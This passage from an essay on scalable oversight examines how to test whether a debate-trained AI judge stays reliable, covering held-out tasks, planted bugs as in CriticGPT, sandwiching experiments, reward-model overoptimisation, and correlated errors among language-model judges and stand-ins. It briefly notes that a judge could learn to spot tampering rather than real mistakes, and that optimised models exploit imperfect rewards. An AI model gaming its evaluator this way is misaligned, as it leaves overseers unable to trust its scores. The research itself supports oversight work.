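The researchers must not look at the answers until the run is over. If they look earlier, they can stop at the checkpoint that scores best, which they couldn't do on a task without known answers. The fair score is the one at a training step chosen before the run.

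No one seems to have published a run of the whole procedure, though a company may have done one privately. Radhakrishnan said the main bottleneck was a shortage of tasks. Three years later, Kenton and colleagues still call transfer to domains without verifiable answers the most critical open question about their results.

Indirect evidence on whether a judge's skill carries over is mixed. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes an encouraging study, JudgeRLVR, which trained a judge on mathematics using only "right" or "wrong" as the signal. The judge reportedly also worked on code, logic and general reasoning, where it did better than judges trained with rewards designed for those subjects. The proposed explanation is that a right-or-wrong signal contains nothing specific to mathematics. A judge trained alongside debaters learns from the same kind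 of signal.

Other results are less encouraging. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) compared judges on new questions and on new responses to questions from their training. Nearly all of them did worse on the new questions. Judges trained by supervised learning, as Anthropic's was, usually lost the least. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) trained small modules that adjust a frozen judge's ratings to match people's. Modules moved to a different benchmark had an average error of 0.850, compared with 0.473 for modules trained on the benchmark itself. Modules transferred well between similar criteria. For example, one trained to rate the fluency of summaries had an error of 0.201 on their consistency, against 0.199 for one trained on consistency. But modules trained on assistant replies or conversations made several of the ratings of summaries worse. The experiments are preliminary,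 but they suggest that the choice of the held-back task could decide the result. Freeze and transfer is also a harder test than these, because the debaters keep training against the judge in the new subject.

For the question of transfer, the sample size is the number of tasks held back. Ten thousand questions from one task still make a sample of one. If the judge's skill carries over to all of n tasks, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

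1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The formula gives 63% for three tasks and 26% for ten. A team with ten labelled tasks could hold back each in turn, but would have to repeat the co-training ten times. The formula also assumes that the held-back tasks are a random sample of the tasks that matter, but tasks with known answers are not such a sample.

### Planting errors

An experimenter who puts a flaw into an answer knows the altered answer is wrong, even if nobody knows whether the original was right. The judge then reads a debate about the altered answer, and the experimenter checks whether the judge rejects it. The test uses the unlabelled material, so the judge doesn't have to move to a new subject.

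McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used the method at OpenAI to train and test CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reviews code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also had to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Critiques are much easier to rate when the rater knows the bug. Otherwise, the rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is valid or whether the critique has missed something serious.

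The models caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors in ChatGPT's output. Results on planted errors can therefore be too optimistic. The set of natural errors is also biased, because it contains only bugs that a person had already noticed. Neither set includes natural errors that everyone overlooked, which are the most important ones for oversight to catch.

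A judge may also be able to detect that an error was planted. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered code from untouched code. Small models did poorly, but performance improved smoothly with size. A large judge that trains on planted errors could learn to recognise tampering instead of mistakes, so the planted errors used in the test should be kept out of the judge's training data.

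A judge that rejects everything will catch every planted error, so it should read the originals as well as the altered versions. The useful number is

gap = share of originals accepted − share of altered answers accepted

A judge that always rejects, or always accepts, scores 0. Some originals will already be wrong. If their share is q, and the judge accepts natural and planted errors equally often, then

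gap = (1 − q) × (TPR − FPR)

If J is 0.5 and 20% of the originals are wrong, the gap is 0.4. The gap understates the judge's ability, but by the same proportion at every checkpoint as long as the originals don't change.

*TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test of how language models handle professional codes of ethics, shows why the originals matter. Before freezing the judge, the researchers ran it 110 times on eleven invented cases, each built to contain a violation. It never answered "not violated" or "unclear". This shows, as they say, that the judge doesn't let obvious conflicts pass, but a judge that always answered "violated" would have done the same. The 110 runs also covered only eleven cases. By the formula for tasks, eleven cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 24%.

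Using models to plant the errors costs less, and McAleese and colleagues suggest it might also produce more natural mistakes. But models sometimes fail to plant an error, as with some of the edits in the caption experiment by Huang, Du and Snoek. Someone has to check at least a sample, or the judge will lose marks for accepting answers that are still correct.

In a debate, the experimenter should also check why the judge rejected an altered answer. If the critic objected to something else and never mentioned the planted flaw, the judge was right only by luck. McAleese and colleagues had raters score separately whether each critique included the known bug.

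### Expert labels for questions beyond the judge

Some questions are too hard for the judge but not for specialists. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turns an earlier proposal by Cotra into an experimental design for such questions, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts work with the model, without help from the experts, until they are convinced its answers are reliable. The experts then mark the results, and the researchers improve the method and repeat the cycle. They aim for a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert can mark the answer to a truly uncheckable question.

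In the first experiment, non-experts could chat with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of specialised exam questions. The others came from QuALITY and were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with participants given five minutes per story.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
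| Participants with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with the model, weighted majority vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants working with the model did better than the participants or the model alone. They were also overconfident. When their combined vote had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 88% of the time on the reading questions and 81% on the exam questions. Without an answer key, they could not have known that about one in five of their most confident exam answers was wrong.

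The experiment was easier than real oversight in some ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. The researchers used existing answer keys in place of experts. Each task had only four participants, because the team had excluded one person from each group who outperformed the model when working alone. The design requires non-experts who are weaker than the model, but the exclusions also made it harder to detect cases where the model doesn't help.

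To apply this to a co-trained judge, a team can train it on questions whose answers are easy to obtain and save a smaller set of harder, expert-labelled questions for the test. The team should choose the hard questions by subject or by the experts' rating of difficulty, not by taking those the starting judge got wrong. On two-choice questions, a judge that only guesses would go from 0% to about 50% on the questions it first got wrong, without improving.

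Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the non-experts with weak language models and tested them on nine tasks, without training any models. The judge did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, the advantage was small or absent. Gains on hidden-passage questions, like those in Anthropic's experiment, may therefore not carry over to debaters that are more capable than the judge but have no extra information. Radhakrishnan thought differences in capability were probably more relevant to future oversight than differences in information.

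Expert labels contain mistakes too. McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When other contractors reviewed the critic's complaints, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critic, a second contractor gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Expert labels are likely to be least reliable on the hardest questions, and they don't exist for questions experts can't answer.

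### A stronger judge as a stand-in for the truth

For subjective tasks, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with a small debater model and a small judge, and using a more powerful language model, held out of training, as a proxy for the truth. The reference judges discussed earlier measure how the debaters change, and the proxy replaces the known answers used to check whether those judges are right.

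The method goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who wanted to know what happens when a model trains for a long time against an imperfect reward. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train and validate smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold one. The gold score rose at first and then fell. When the optimisation consisted of picking the best of n answers, the curve was

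gold score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to each small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at d = α/β.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes its gold model as a stand-in for human annotators. Within the experiment the gold model can't be wrong, because the researchers defined the truth as whatever it preferred. In a debate run, the truth doesn't depend on the stand-in, which will sometimes make the same mistakes as the judge it is supposed to check.

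#### How agreement can rise without any gain

Suppose a judge and its stand-in are each 80% accurate on two-choice questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100%. In general, if the judge is wrong on a share a of the questions, the stand-in on a share b, and both together on a share w, then

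agreement = 1 − a − b + 2w

| Judge's accuracy | Stand-in's accuracy | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 4% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 7% | 74% |
| 90% | 80% | 2% | 74% |
| 80% | 80% | 13% | 86% |
| 90% | 80% | 3% | 76% |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | 100% |

Agreement can rise from 68% to 74% because the judge's accuracy has improved by ten points and its errors are independent of the stand-in's, or because its accuracy has not changed and it shares a few more errors with the stand-in. An improvement can even lower agreement. When a judge goes from the fourth row to the fifth, it stops making ten points' worth of errors that it shared with the stand-in, and agreement drops from 86% to 76%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest agreement would therefore favour judges that make the same errors as the stand-in.

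#### How often language models share errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on a multiple-choice leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

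The researchers also used some of the models as judges. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and underestimated that of stronger ones, because it couldn't give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong. If the debaters become more accurate than the stand-in during training, their measured accuracy could level off while their real accuracy keeps rising.

Stand-ins are also biased towards models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked a large Qwen model to mark other models' answers. It rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

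The newest measurements come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They gave judges 400 pairs of answers in which the better one was known, and calculated how strongly the judges' errors correlated. From the average correlation ρ they worked out how many independent judges a group of n is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Group | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number |
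|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 of 3 |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 of 5 |

The three models in the top row made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A panel of leading models from different companies therefore provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests. On 300 pairs about safety, the models averaged only 71% accuracy and their errors correlated at 0.60. This is a reason for caution about using such panels on subjective tasks, although part of the gap may come from disputable labels.

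The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. This supports the DeepMind suggestion, in which a small judge trains and a much stronger model checks it. But when the stand-in scores proposals, the errors that matter are those it shares with the debater. A debater that approaches the stand-in's ability will probably share more of its mistakes, and the stand-in will mark those wrong answers correct.

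A weaker stand-in from a different family shares fewer errors with the judge, but it understates the judge's gain more. Even independent errors shrink a measured gain, just as mistakes in an answer key do. A real gain of 5 points shows up as 4.2 points when measured against a stand-in that is 92% accurate, but as only 1.6 points against one that is 66% accurate.

A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to apply marking criteria, and found that their errors correlated too. Possible causes include shared training data and overly literal reading, but the data couldn't distinguish between them. Training a judge doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three small models as judges, the models' average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17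 to 0.15. But those judges didn't face debaters searching for arguments that would fool them.

One way to reduce shared errors is to give the stand-in only the question, the proposed answer and any source documents, without the debate. Debate arguments that mislead the training judge then can't mislead the stand-in, though a persuasive proposed answer can still mislead both.

#### What can be learned from disagreement

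Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. If two judges disagree on 30% of two-choice questions, one of them is wrong on each of those questions, so their average error rate is at least 15%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning by working out every combination of accuracies and shared errors consistent with a set of verdicts. This method can prove, without known answers, that at least one judge falls below a required standard. It can't prove that a judge is good, because two judges that are always wrong in the same way also agree completely.

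Measuring the stand-in's errors requires some known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set, and in some of their tests they used 100 labelled examples for each new setting. For a debate run, experts could label 100 questions from the target task to estimate how often the stand-in is right and how often it shares the judge's mistakes. The standard error of an accuracy near 80% would be four percentage points, so 100 questions are enough to expose a bad stand-in but not to confirm a five-point gain in the judge's accuracy. The experts would also have to label proposals from later checkpoints, since the stand-in's error rates, like the judge's, can change as the debaters train.
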